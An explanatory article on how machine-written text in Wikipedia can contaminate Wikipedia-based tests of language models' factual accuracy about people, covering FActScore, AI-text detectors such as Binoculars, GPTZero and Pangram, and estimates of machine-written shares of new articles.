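# AI-written text in Wikipedia and its effect on tests of factual accuracy about people

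## How is Wikipedia used to check what language models say about people?

Researchers often use Wikipedia, an online encyclopedia written by volunteers, to check whether the text that language models produce about people is accurate. These models include the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers ask a model about a person, compare the answer with that person's Wikipedia article, and count how much of the answer the article supports. The article is called the reference, meaning the text that the test treats as correct.

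Since late 2022, some Wikipedia editors have used language models to write or rewrite articles, and some of this text contains invented facts or citations that do not support it. A test that relies on Wikipedia may therefore check a model's output against errors generated by another model. How much this matters depends on how volunteers build an article and how the tests use it.

### How volunteers build an article

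Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and no editor-in-chief approves the text. Instead, editors hold one another to shared rules, and the most important rule is about sources. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as it stood in April 2024, everything in an article must be attributable to a reliable published source, so that readers can check that nobody made it up. Editors must leave out a statement that no reliable source has published, even if they know it is true. An earlier wording of the policy summarized this as "verifiability, not truth".

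Wikipedia requires statements to be attributable to a source, but not all of them need a citation. Editors must add an inline citation (a note in the text that leads to the source) only for quotations, statements that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and contentious material about living or recently dead people. A plain sentence about where somebody went to school may have no citation. When a sentence does have one, the source must directly support it, and whoever added the sentence must show that it does. An editor who checks the source and does not find the statement there can delete the sentence or tag it "failed verification". Editors may not cite one Wikipedia article to support another, because Wikipedia is user-generated. Researchers who use Wikipedia as a reference are therefore relying on it in a way that its own editors may not.

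Wikipedia applies a stricter rule to biographies. Under the May 2024 version of its biographies of living persons policy, editors must immediately remove contentious material about a living person, whether flattering or damaging, without discussion if it has no source or a poor one. The rule covers anyone born in the past 115 years unless a reliable source has confirmed their death, and it can extend for up to two years after death. Editors must also watch for circular reporting, in which a publication repeats a claim from Wikipedia and an editor later cites that publication as proof of the claim.

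Some of these rules make a biography an imperfect answer key for checking a model's claims. Editors deliberately leave out some true statements about people who are not well known, because they should include only what bears on the person's notability and give only the year of birth if the person objects to the full date. When reliable sources give different birth dates, the article must list each date.

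The rules mostly take effect after text is public, so a sentence may be checked later or not at all. Later checking is possible because an article's revision history publicly records each version, the time of each change and the account that made it. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, read the histories of 45 suspicious new articles, along with their creators' activity logs, to work out why people had posted them. Researchers can also use the revision history to retrieve earlier versions of articles. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, collected tens of thousands of pages as they stood on 1 January of each year from 2018 to 2025.

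### Why evaluators chose Wikipedia

The best-known test of this kind is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The researchers chose biographies because these consist largely of specific statements that a reader can check, whereas other kinds of text contain more opinion. Biographies also span nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. The researchers judged that Wikipedia covers people reasonably well and is reasonably consistent with itself.

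Wikipedia's breadth, standards of curation and flexible licence, to which Brooks and colleagues attribute its popularity as training data, also make it suitable as a reference. Anyone may download a snapshot (also called a dump), which is a copy of the whole database as it stood on one date, so two laboratories can test different models against identical text. Each person normally has one article, so a program can find the right text. Citations lend the articles authority, but FActScore checks claims only against the article's text and does not open the cited sources.

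### FActScore step by step

Min and colleagues began by choosing 183 people who had both a Wikipedia article and an entry in Wikidata, a database of structured entries about people, places and things. They sorted the candidates into twenty groups, by four world regions and five levels of fame, and sampled evenly across the groups. They measured fame by how often Wikipedia mentioned the person or how many views the person's page had, whichever number was larger. People below 100 were "very rare", and those at 100,000 or above were "very frequent". The results later showed that a sample of only celebrities would have overstated the models' accuracy.

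Every model got the same prompt, "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name, and all responses except refusals were kept. The models were InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, and PerplexityAI, a commercial product that combines a language model with a search engine to look up documents while answering, which is called retrieval.

The researchers then split the biographies into atomic claims (their own term is "atomic facts"), short statements that each carry one piece of information, such as "she was born in Lyon". Sentences were too large to judge because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. InstructGPT made the first split, and human annotators corrected it, splitting its claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 claims each.

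Other annotators, freelancers with fact-checking experience, then searched English Wikipedia for each claim and gave it one of three labels. "Supported" meant that Wikipedia backed the claim. "Not-supported" meant that Wikipedia either contradicted the claim or didn't cover it. "Irrelevant" meant that the claim had no bearing on the person or depended on another claim that had already been found unsupported. One biography said that Ylona Garcia had appeared on the television series *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. The annotators found no support for her appearance, so they marked the claim that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show as irrelevant.

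The score follows from simple division:

factual precision of one biography = claims that the reference supports ÷ all claims in the biography

A model's FActScore is the average of this figure over all the people for whom it produced a biography. The published percentages for ChatGPT imply that irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, since 50.0 supported, 27.5 not supported and 8.3 irrelevant give 50.0 ÷ 85.8, or 58.3%. All claims have equal weight, so an invented criminal conviction lowers a model's score no more than a wrong release date for a film. Because the score measures only precision, a model can do well by writing little or by refusing hard cases. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the refusal rate and the number of claims next to the score.

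Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic estimator. InstructGPT splits each biography into claims. For each claim, a program retrieves five passages of at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) each from the person's own page in a snapshot of English Wikipedia dated 1 April 2023. Another language model acts as judge, reading the passages and the claim and answering "True or False?" One variant uses LLaMA, an open model from Meta, as the judge and adds a separate statistical test of how likely the claim's wording is given Wikipedia's text. It accepts a claim only if both methods do. A simpler variant uses ChatGPT as the judge, without the statistical test. The table compares both variants with the human annotators.

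| Model under test | Human annotators | LLaMA judge with added test | ChatGPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 41.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 58.7% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 61.6% | 72.3% |

The three systems date from 2022 and early 2023, so their scores don't show how accurate current models are. The estimator's reliability still matters because later researchers adopted the method. Min and colleagues report an error below 2%, which holds if one picks the better judge for each model. With the wrong judge, the estimate for PerplexityAI is almost ten points too low. The error is also a difference between two averages, so a false claim that the judge accepts and a true one that it rejects cancel out. Agreement on single claims is lower than the 2% figure suggests.

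The check depends mostly on passages retrieved from Wikipedia. When the researchers withheld them and let ChatGPT judge from memory, it gave InstructGPT a score of 82.1%, nearly double the human figure. Because ChatGPT relies on the passages to judge strictly, a false sentence in one can mislead it.

Every model was much less accurate about obscure people. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most famous group to 16% for the least famous. Scores therefore depend heavily on articles about little-known people, which presumably have the fewest readers who would notice a mistake.

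The team used the estimator to score 6,500 biographies written by twelve models and by humans, which would have cost $26,000 to do by hand. Others have since rebuilt the tool with open models. *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps the two core steps, extracting claims and checking them against a knowledge source. It also assumes, as the original did, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim counts equally, and that the source does not contradict itself.

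### What the score measures

Suppose a model writes a short biography of Edda Korvald, an invented Norwegian bridge engineer, and it contains ten atomic claims. The table compares each claim with the facts of her life and with her Wikipedia article, which are also invented.

| Claim | True? | In the article | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her birth year was 1951 | Yes | Same | Supported |
| Her birthplace was Bergen | Yes | Same | Supported |
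| She was a civil engineer | Yes | Same | Supported |
| She studied in Trondheim | Yes | Same | Supported |
| She designed the Halsvik bridge | Yes | Same | Supported |
| The bridge opened in 1988 | Yes | Same | Supported |
| She won a national engineering prize | No | Same false statement | Supported |
| She wrote a textbook on cables | Yes | No mention | Not supported |
| She taught in Oslo | No | No mention | Not supported |
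| She died in 2015 | No | 2016 | Not supported |

The article supports seven of the ten claims, so the factual precision is 70%. Seven of the claims are also true, but they are not the same seven. The prize is a shared error, a false statement that appears in both the answer and the article, so the test counts it as correct. The test counts the textbook as a mistake, although it is real, because the article doesn't mention it. These two errors cancel out in the score. If an editor deletes the prize from the article, the model's score drops to 60% although its answer has not changed. If another editor then adds the textbook, the score returns to 70%, and the seven supported claims are now the seven true ones.

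The score measures agreement with the article, so a copy of the article would get a perfect score even if the article contained errors. The score is guaranteed to equal the share of true claims only if the article is correct and contains every true thing the model might mention. Min and colleagues define a claim as supported or unsupported by a given source that users trust, and deliberately avoid asking whether it is true everywhere. They also observe that PerplexityAI would have earned a perfect score by copying the right Wikipedia page.

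The team used only small samples to examine how far real Wikipedia articles fall short of being correct and complete. To check completeness, they took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and searched the whole web for evidence. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention. That is 10%, but with only 30 claims the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

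Evidence on correctness came from 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. One was that the film *Kick* brought the Indian film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a debut director. The model took this from a Wikipedia sentence that failed verification, because the news story it cited did not support it. A table in Wikipedia correctly listed only one award, and the contradiction exposed the mistake. Without the table, the annotators would probably have marked the claim as supported and counted the repeated error in the model's favor.

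We cannot tell from one case in 30 how common such errors are. Both checks also looked only at claims that the annotators had rejected, while shared errors are among the claims they accepted.

Some of the annotators' disagreements also involved inconsistencies within Wikipedia. For example, English Wikipedia gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer, an Australian politician, started as ambassador to the Holy See. Such cases made up 5% of the disagreements, far fewer than cases where annotators interpreted the same evidence differently.

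### Reference contamination

In machine learning, "contamination" usually means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers, so the model can score well from memory. Reference contamination means instead that the reference itself contains machine-written errors. Evaluators can guard against the usual kind by writing questions that no model has seen, but this doesn't fix reference contamination if the answers still come from the same articles.

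The usual worry that a model has already seen the test material is weaker for biographies, because anyone who prompts for a biography is asking the model to recall what it has read. Developers train their models on Wikipedia, and Huang and colleagues point out that it was one of the five datasets behind GPT-3. The larger problem is that a check against Wikipedia misses an error when the article and the model both make it.

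How much machine-written text a test can pick up depends on the date of its Wikipedia snapshot. FActScore's copy dates from about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there had been little time for such text to build up, but the copy also lacks everything that has happened since. A newer copy has newer facts, but also any machine-written errors that editors have not yet caught. Brooks and colleagues found that by August 2024, detection software was flagging over 5% of newly created English articles as machine-written.

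Wikipedia had errors long before it had AI-written text. In May 2005 an anonymous user posted a hoax biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler, full of false allegations, and the Nadiadwala sentence shows that more ordinary mistakes survive too. Evaluators knew this but used Wikipedia anyway because they reasonably believed it was right far more often than the models they were testing. An occasional false sentence does not change that, but machine-written text becomes a new problem for the tests if it adds errors faster than editors remove them, or if its errors resemble those of the models under test. Similar errors would matter even in small numbers. If another language model has filled a gap in an article with a plausible guess, the model under test may well make the same guess on its own, whereas it has no particular reason to repeat a date that a human editor misremembered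 unless it has read the article.

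## How reliably can machine-written text be recognised?

Researchers judge a detection method by its detection rate, the share of machine-written texts it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags. Good software and experienced readers both recognise most articles written entirely by a language model. Software does much worse on short passages that a model added to a human article or reworked within one, and its detection rate on real Wikipedia articles is unknown.

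### Binoculars

Brooks and colleagues used two detectors, Binoculars and GPTZero, in their study of new Wikipedia articles. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which is open source. It is designed to work without training on examples of machine-written text, and needs only two existing language models that are similar to each other.

A language model processes a text one token at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The lower the probability of the token that actually follows, the more surprising that token is to the model. Binoculars runs both models over the text and computes a ratio:

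score = log perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

The top of the ratio measures how surprising the text is to one model. For a text of L tokens, where P₁ stands for that model's probabilities,

log perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log P₁(actual next token)

The bottom measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. With P₂ for the second model's probabilities,

log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ [P₁(v) × log P₂(v), summed over every possible token v]

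Here the program considers every token the first model might produce next, regardless of which token actually follows. It calculates how unexpected each would be given the second model's predictions, then averages the results, weighted by the first model's probabilities. This average is a baseline for how unexpected the next token should be if a machine were writing.

Suppose that after the words "She was born in", both models give Paris a probability of 50% and Lyon and Bergen 25% each. In base-2 logarithms, the surprise is 1 for Paris and 2 for either of the other cities. The baseline is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. The ratio of surprise to baseline at this point is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, if the text continues with Paris, and 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33, if it continues with Bergen. The real score is the average surprise over the whole text divided by the average baseline.

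A low ratio means that the writer kept choosing words that language models rate as likely. Models trained on similar data tend to do this, whereas people's word choices differ more from a model's predictions than a similar model's do. Human texts score about 1 on average, and Hans and colleagues count anything below 0.901 as machine-written.

Perplexity alone would not be enough, because an odd subject makes any text surprising. When Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text, so a detector that used only perplexity would have classified it as human. But the baseline was also high, and the ratio of perplexity to baseline was 0.73, well inside the machine range. On news, fiction and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging only one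 human text in 10,000.

Binoculars can also mistake human writing for machine text if its two models saw that writing in training. When a passage appears many times in the training data, a model can predict each next word almost perfectly, so the passage looks like something a model would write. The United States Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested were classified as machine-written. Brooks and colleagues point out that the two models, both versions of Falcon, were trained on Wikipedia, so its articles could cause the same error. An ordinary article appears in training data far less often than the Constitution, so the effect is probably weaker, but nobody has measured it separately.

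### GPTZero and Pangram

GPTZero and Pangram are commercial detectors. Their developers train a neural network on many texts, each labeled as human-written or machine-written, until it can tell the two kinds apart. The network may use patterns that its developers cannot name, whereas anyone can recompute a Binoculars score by hand from the two models' probabilities.

GPTZero also relied on perplexity at first, along with "burstiness" (how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence) and other features. According to its support page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, updated in July 2026, GPTZero dropped both measures in autumn 2023 and switched to deep learning. In a summary of its technical report, the company describes a model that sorts text into human, AI and mixed, with finer classes for kinds of AI writing. It tells users that it would rather miss some machine-written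 text than wrongly flag a student. Brooks and colleagues, who ran the software in 2024, called it a black box. They used only its estimate of the probability that a machine wrote the entire text, so an article with a few machine-written paragraphs could easily go unflagged.

Pangram Labs has disclosed more about its method. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024), who both work for the company, describe starting with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier. They had language models write counterparts to some of these documents on the same subjects, so that the network could not tell human from machine text by topic alone. After a first round of training, they ran the network on the rest of the human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged as machine-written. They added those documents and new machine-written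 counterparts to the training set and trained the network again, which improved it more than training on millions of easier examples did.

Pangram correctly classified 99% of the 1,976 documents in its developer's own test, which covered ten kinds of writing and eight language models. On Wikipedia text in seven languages other than English, its accuracy ranged from 98.3% to almost 100%. In the same report, GPTZero missed 10% of machine-written documents and wrongly flagged 2% of human-written ones, but these are a competitor's figures. All the machine-written documents in these tests were complete texts that a model wrote on request.

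### Human readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tested how well people and software could recognise machine-written text, using the same texts for both. They took short nonfiction articles from American newspapers and magazines and had a language model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Readers saw 60 articles at a time, half of them machine-written, labelled each one as human-written or machine-written, and explained their choice.

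Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, did about as well as chance. They detected 57% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. Five readers who regularly used language models for writing or editing detected 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%, without any training or feedback. Their average confidence was only slightly higher, at 4.4, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

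One of the first five people the researchers hired was nearly perfect, so they looked for others with a similar background. The final five were therefore not a random sample of heavy users. One of them caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the set that also contained articles by Claude. But the majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

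The table shows how many of the 30 machine-written articles in each set the readers and the software detected. Binoculars appears twice because its developers supply two thresholds, one chosen to maximise accuracy and a stricter one chosen to keep false alarms very low.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experienced readers | 100% | 100% | 97% |
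| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 97% | 77% |
| Binoculars, accuracy threshold | 100% | 93% | 73% |
| Binoculars, strict threshold | 97% | 80% | 10% |

Pangram raised the only false alarm across the 90 human-written articles in these sets. Binoculars and GPTZero did much worse on text from o1-pro, then the newest of the three models, so a detection rate measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next. Most detectors also become less reliable when a model's output is rewritten, though experienced readers still recognised it well.

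These articles came from professional newsrooms, and Wikipedia's style may mislead readers differently. The inexperienced readers often took a neutral tone as a sign of machine writing, but Wikipedia requires one. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) found the same belief among students in Vermont, while Wikipedia editors were more likely to suspect enthusiastic or promotional prose. The paper argues that people flag text that does not fit its setting, which is different from detecting who wrote it. The study did not check whether the editors' suspicions were correct, so it gives no accuracy figure for them.

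### Setting a threshold

A detector gives each text a score, and its user decides which scores count as machine-written. A lenient threshold catches more machine-written text but also flags more human writing. The right threshold for news stories may be wrong for encyclopedia articles, so Brooks and colleagues set their own. They collected 2,965 English articles from before March 2022, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Hardly anyone had used a language model to write for Wikipedia by then, so they could treat every flag on these articles as a false alarm. They chose thresholds that would flag about 1% of them. At those thresholds, GPTZero flagged 39 articles (1.3%) and Binoculars flagged 31 (1.0%). The researchers applied the same thresholds to articles from August 2024.

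This sets the false positive rate but leaves the miss rate unknown. Measuring the miss rate would require Wikipedia articles known to be machine-written. Researchers could generate some themselves, but the rate they measured would depend on which models and prompts they chose and how much a human then edited the text. Brooks and colleagues did not want to guess how real editors use these tools, so they did not estimate the miss rate. They subtracted the false positive rate from the share of new articles flagged and called the result a lower bound.

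A little algebra shows how much the missing figure matters. If p is the share of articles that are machine-written, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share flagged = p × d + (1 − p) × f

and so

p = (share flagged − f) ÷ (d − f)

Estimating how many articles are machine-written from the number a detector flags requires knowing its false positive rate and the share of machine-written articles it catches. Suppose a detector flags 5% of articles and its false positive rate is 1%. If it catches every machine-written article, about 4% of the articles are machine-written. If it catches 80%, the figure is about 5.1%, and if it catches 40%, it is about 10.3%.

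The method also assumes that the detector errs as often on new human-written articles as on old ones, which may not hold. Volunteers have had years to polish the older articles, and Brooks and colleagues found that the detectors rated older articles with more edits as slightly more machine-like. The Falcon models may also have been trained on the older articles, but not on articles from August 2024, because the models date from 2023. Both effects would produce more false alarms on old articles than on new ones, which would make the estimate too low. A trained classifier could have the opposite bias. If its developers trained it on old Wikipedia articles labeled as human, it may produce fewer false alarms on those articles than on new ones.

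### Text that resembles real edits

Volunteers often use a language model for part of an article, such as a summary or an extra paragraph. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026), in *TSM-BENCH*, tested whether detectors can recognize text of this kind. They worked from surveys in which Wikipedia editors described how they use language models, and simulated four editing jobs:

- Writing the opening paragraph of a new section. GPT-4o first turned the human-written original into a list of questions, and a program searched the web for answers. The model then wrote a paragraph from the questions and the passages that the search had found.
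- Continuing a paragraph. The model got the first half of a human-written paragraph and wrote the rest in the same way, so the finished text mixed human and machine writing.
- Summarizing. The model read the body of an article and wrote the introduction that stands at the top of the page.
- Neutralizing biased text. The model got a sentence that editors had once corrected for bias, or in English also a whole paragraph, and had to make it neutral with as few changes as possible.

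The human-written texts came from English, Portuguese and Vietnamese Wikipedia, and all predate ChatGPT. Six models produced a counterpart to each: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. This gave 152,910 machine-written texts. Half the texts in every test were human-written, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The researchers first tested four ready-made detectors (Binoculars, RADAR, Desklib and e5-small) on English text from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o had only been told to write a Wikipedia article about a given subject, all four were right more than 93% of the time. On the editing tasks, their accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%.

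A second experiment covered all six models and three languages. It compared seven methods that need little or no training (Binoculars, two versions of Fast-DetectGPT, LLR, BiScope, Revise-Detect and GECScore) with two classifiers, XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa. The researchers trained each classifier separately for every combination of task, language and model. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models.

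| Editing job | Binoculars, English | Binoculars, Portuguese | Binoculars, Vietnamese | Trained classifiers, English | Trained classifiers, Portuguese | Trained classifiers, Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph | 57.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 86.8 | 83.0 | 85.9 |
| Continued paragraph | 52.1 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| Summary | 60.4 | 67.6 | 66.4 | 90.9 | 91.8 | 89.8 |
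| Neutralized sentence | 51.9 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| Neutralized paragraph | 57.1 | – | – | 79.7 | – | – |

The best untrained method in English was usually GECScore, which measures how much a grammar checker would correct in a text, on the theory that people make more mistakes than machines. It reached about 76% on opening paragraphs and summaries, but only 56% on continued paragraphs.

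These accuracies overstate how useful the detectors are to anyone who needs few false alarms. When half the texts are machine-written, the detection rate minus the false positive rate equals 2 × accuracy − 1. For Binoculars on English opening paragraphs, that difference is about 16 percentage points, and the researchers had already chosen the threshold that maximised it. At a false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars would therefore catch at most about 17% of machine-written paragraphs, and the trained classifiers at most about 75%.

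Detection is harder here partly because instructions and source material make the model's text more like a person's. Sentences rewritten in a neutral tone are an extreme case, since the human edits that the models imitated deleted only 14% of the words and added 7%. A detector that misses such a sentence overlooks very little machine-written text, and a light change of tone is unlikely to introduce an invented fact. The weak results on opening and continued paragraphs matter more for tests of factual accuracy, because the model adds new statements in those paragraphs.

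Training a detector helps only if the examples resemble the text it will be used on. When Quaremba and colleagues trained mDeBERTa on complete articles written to order, it learned to rely on superficial signs such as the symbols that mark section headings, and it classified at most 73.3% of the English editing texts correctly. When they trained it on opening paragraphs and summaries instead, its accuracy averaged 89.7% across all their English tests, including complete articles, news and reviews. A classifier trained on only one editing task did poorly on the others, so developers would need examples of many tasks.

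Quaremba and colleagues did not test GPTZero or Pangram. Both might do better than the open detectors, but their high scores on complete articles are not enough to show this. Binoculars also scored above 93% on complete articles and then fell close to chance.

### Translated and non-native writing

Early detectors often wrongly flagged writing by people who had learned English as a second language as machine-written. In a 2023 study cited by Hans and colleagues, Liang and colleagues found that commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of essays from an English test for non-native speakers. Learners' smaller vocabularies make their sentences more predictable, which could explain why detectors based on perplexity flagged them.

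Later detectors appear to have reduced this problem. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays by learners of English and on grammatically corrected versions of the same essays, and it classified 99.67% of both sets as human. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the 91 English-test essays that Liang and colleagues had used, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian university students. They found that an updated version of GPTZero still flagged 7.7% of the 91 essays, or 1.1% excluding those it marked only as possibly containing AI text. The developers of Binoculars and Pangram tested their own detectors, and Pangram's developers also tested GPTZero, a competitor. All of these tests used student essays, which differ from encyclopedia articles.

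Translation remains a bigger problem for detectors. Weber-Wulff and colleagues, as reported by Morgenstern and colleagues, tested 14 detectors on human-written text. Average accuracy was 96% on untranslated text but 76% on text that software had translated into English. Wikipedia contains many translated articles. Brooks and colleagues found that one prolific contributor to Italian Wikipedia had created 57 articles that Binoculars flagged as machine-written and GPTZero did not. The contributor had noted that the articles were translated from French Wikipedia.

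If software translated an article that a person wrote, a detector may correctly flag the wording as machine-written, but the facts may all come from the human original, so the flag can mislead an evaluator. Even if the false positive rate is 1% across all articles, it can be much higher among translations.

### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if machine-written articles are rare enough. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written articles and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 new articles, assuming 5% are machine-written, and for 1,000 older articles, assuming 0.5% are.

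| | 1,000 new articles | 1,000 older articles |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 50 | 5 |
| Human-written | 950 | 995 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms | 9.5 | about 10 |
| Machine-written articles missed | 10 | 1 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 81% | 29% |

The detector performs equally well on new and older articles and makes about ten false alarms in each group. Four in five of its flags are correct among the new articles, but most are wrong among the older ones. An evaluator who scans the Wikipedia articles behind a test such as FActScore would get results closer to those for the older group, because nearly every article in the test's April 2023 snapshot is older than ChatGPT.

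A detection rate of 80% may also be too optimistic. Binoculars detects at most 17% of machine-written English opening paragraphs. At that rate, the detector would find 8.5 of the 50 machine-written texts among the new articles and still wrongly flag 9.5 human-written ones.

Requiring two detectors to flag an article removes many false alarms, provided that they make different mistakes. In Brooks and colleagues' data, none of the 2,965 older English articles was flagged by both GPTZero and Binoculars, so joint false alarms on such articles probably occur less than once in a thousand. The two detectors jointly flagged 45 of the new articles, compared with about five expected by chance alone. This requirement also misses more machine-written articles, because those flagged by only one detector no longer count.

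## How much new Wikipedia text is machine-written?

Language models probably wrote at least 4% of the articles added to English Wikipedia in August 2024. By late 2025, another detector was flagging about 20% of new articles and drafts, though there seems to be no published data behind that figure. Language models appear to have written much less of the text in existing articles, perhaps 1% in some subjects at the start of 2025. These figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

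### New English articles in August 2024

The 4% figure comes from Brooks and colleagues, who collected articles from Wikipedia's public list of recently created pages. They left out articles under 100 words and tested a random subset of the rest to save money, since GPTZero alone cost $1,000. They compared the resulting 2,909 English articles with the 2,965 from before March 2022 that they had used to set their thresholds.

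| Flagged by | Older articles | New articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 39 (1.3%) | 156 (5.4%) | 4.0 points |
| Binoculars | 31 (1.0%) | 96 (3.3%) | 2.3 points |
| Both | 0 | 45 (1.5%) | 1.5 points |
| At least one | 70 (2.4%) | 207 (7.1%) | 4.8 points |

The published estimate of 4.36% is GPTZero's rate of 5.36% minus a false positive rate of 1%. But GPTZero flagged 39 of the 2,965 older articles, or 1.3%, and subtracting that leaves 4.05%. Brooks and colleagues write that their thresholds flag no more than 1% of the older articles, which would be at most 29, and they do not explain the other ten. This slip matters less than sampling error, which with samples of this size could put the true difference anywhere from about 3.1 to 5.0 percentage points.

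Binoculars gives a lower figure, but the two results are consistent because both are lower bounds. The paper's phrase "as many as 5%" is misleading because it sounds like a maximum.

The 45 articles that both detectors flagged are the strongest evidence in the study. If people had written all 2,909 articles and each detector independently flagged 1% of them by mistake, the expected number flagged by both would be about 0.3 (2,909 × 0.01 × 0.01). At the measured false positive rates, it would be 0.4.

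The detectors might make some of the same mistakes. But probably fewer than one in a thousand older articles set off false alarms in both, which would mean at most about three among the new ones. For false alarms to explain all 45, new human-written articles would have to set off both detectors at least 15 times as often as old ones do.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many machine-written articles the detectors missed, although Brooks and colleagues did not make this estimate. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they trap and checking how many in a second catch are already marked. After subtracting the expected false alarms, about 120 of GPTZero's flags and 67 of Binoculars' are correct. GPTZero caught 45 of those 67, or two-thirds. If it catches two-thirds of all machine-written articles, its 120 correct flags imply a total of about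 180, or 6% of the sample.

That calculation assumes that articles caught by one detector are no easier than average for the other to catch. This is almost certainly wrong, since text written entirely by a model should be easier for both to catch. If so, the detectors missed more articles than the calculation implies, and the true share is above 6%.

### Objections to the 2024 estimate

All of these figures depend on the detectors making false alarms as rarely on new articles as on old ones. Bayer (2024) questioned this in *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles*, a review for *The Signpost*, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write. He pointed out that the older texts came from a ready-made dataset whose creators had removed Wikipedia's markup with a standard program, while Brooks and colleagues downloaded the newer texts as Wikipedia displays them and cleaned them with their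 own code. Detectors can be sensitive to small differences in formatting, so this difference in processing may account for some of the increase. The overlap between the detectors does not rule this out, because a stray symbol could affect both.

The older sample also lacks many of the advertisements and other poor articles posted in earlier years, because editors had deleted them by March 2022. The August 2024 sample still contained such pages, so if detectors tend to mistake human-written advertising for machine text, they will raise more false alarms on that sample. New articles from August 2021, collected within a month of their creation, would have been a better comparison.

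Neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole increase. Formatting or advertising alone would have to quadruple the number of GPTZero's flags, and editors had independently put warnings on most of the 45 articles, in some cases for suspected machine-written text. But the 1% false positive rate is uncertain for the new articles, so the 4.36% figure is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Brooks and colleagues published their code but withheld the list of articles to protect the people who wrote them, so nobody can easily recheck the flags.

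### What the flagged articles contained

Brooks and colleagues read the histories of 45 articles and found that eight promoted a business, restaurant, website or other organization. These eight were often their creators' first articles, and most cited only the organization's own pages. One described an estate in Britain that supposedly once had notable residents. The moderator who deleted it found that the house was for sale and that all the links were dead except one to the town council, which did not mention the estate.

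Another eight articles pushed a political view. One user created five articles about disputed episodes in Albanian history. Shortly before posting an article on a 1920 uprising, the user changed the outcome of a related war from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" in a list of Albania's wars. The same user posted a flagged biography of Elez Isufi, an Albanian military leader who died in 1924. Editors later removed the flagged pages and banned the user for operating several accounts. Two other articles were supposedly about subjects such as a type of weapon or a political movement, but were mostly one-sided material about JD Vance and Volodymyr Zelensky.

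In three cases, the creator had said that the article was a translation. Brooks and colleagues give no count for the last group, in which people who knew a subject well seemed to be using a model as a writing aid. Some of these articles were clearly structured and well cited. Their creators often produced dozens of articles on one narrow subject, such as fungi, Indian cuisine or American football players. The articles on football players matter most for tests of claims about people, because a prolific user can add many biographies of little-known athletes that few others will read.

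These groups may not represent machine-written articles in general. All 45 articles triggered both detectors, so the sample over-represents people who pasted in a model's text with few changes. Several of the articles also had the same creator, so a few prolific users can change the monthly figure considerably. The calculation above, which gave 3.1 to 5.0 points, understates the uncertainty because it treats every article as independent.

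Brooks and colleagues also compared all the articles that at least one detector had flagged with all new articles in four languages.

| | English | French | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles tested | 2,909 | 3,138 | 3,907 | 3,003 |
| Flagged by at least one detector | 207 (7.1%) | 174 (5.5%) | 249 (6.4%) | 206 (6.9%) |
| Footnotes per sentence, flagged | 0.667 | 0.370 | 0.180 | 0.549 |
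| Footnotes per sentence, all new | 0.972 | 0.441 | 0.211 | 0.501 |
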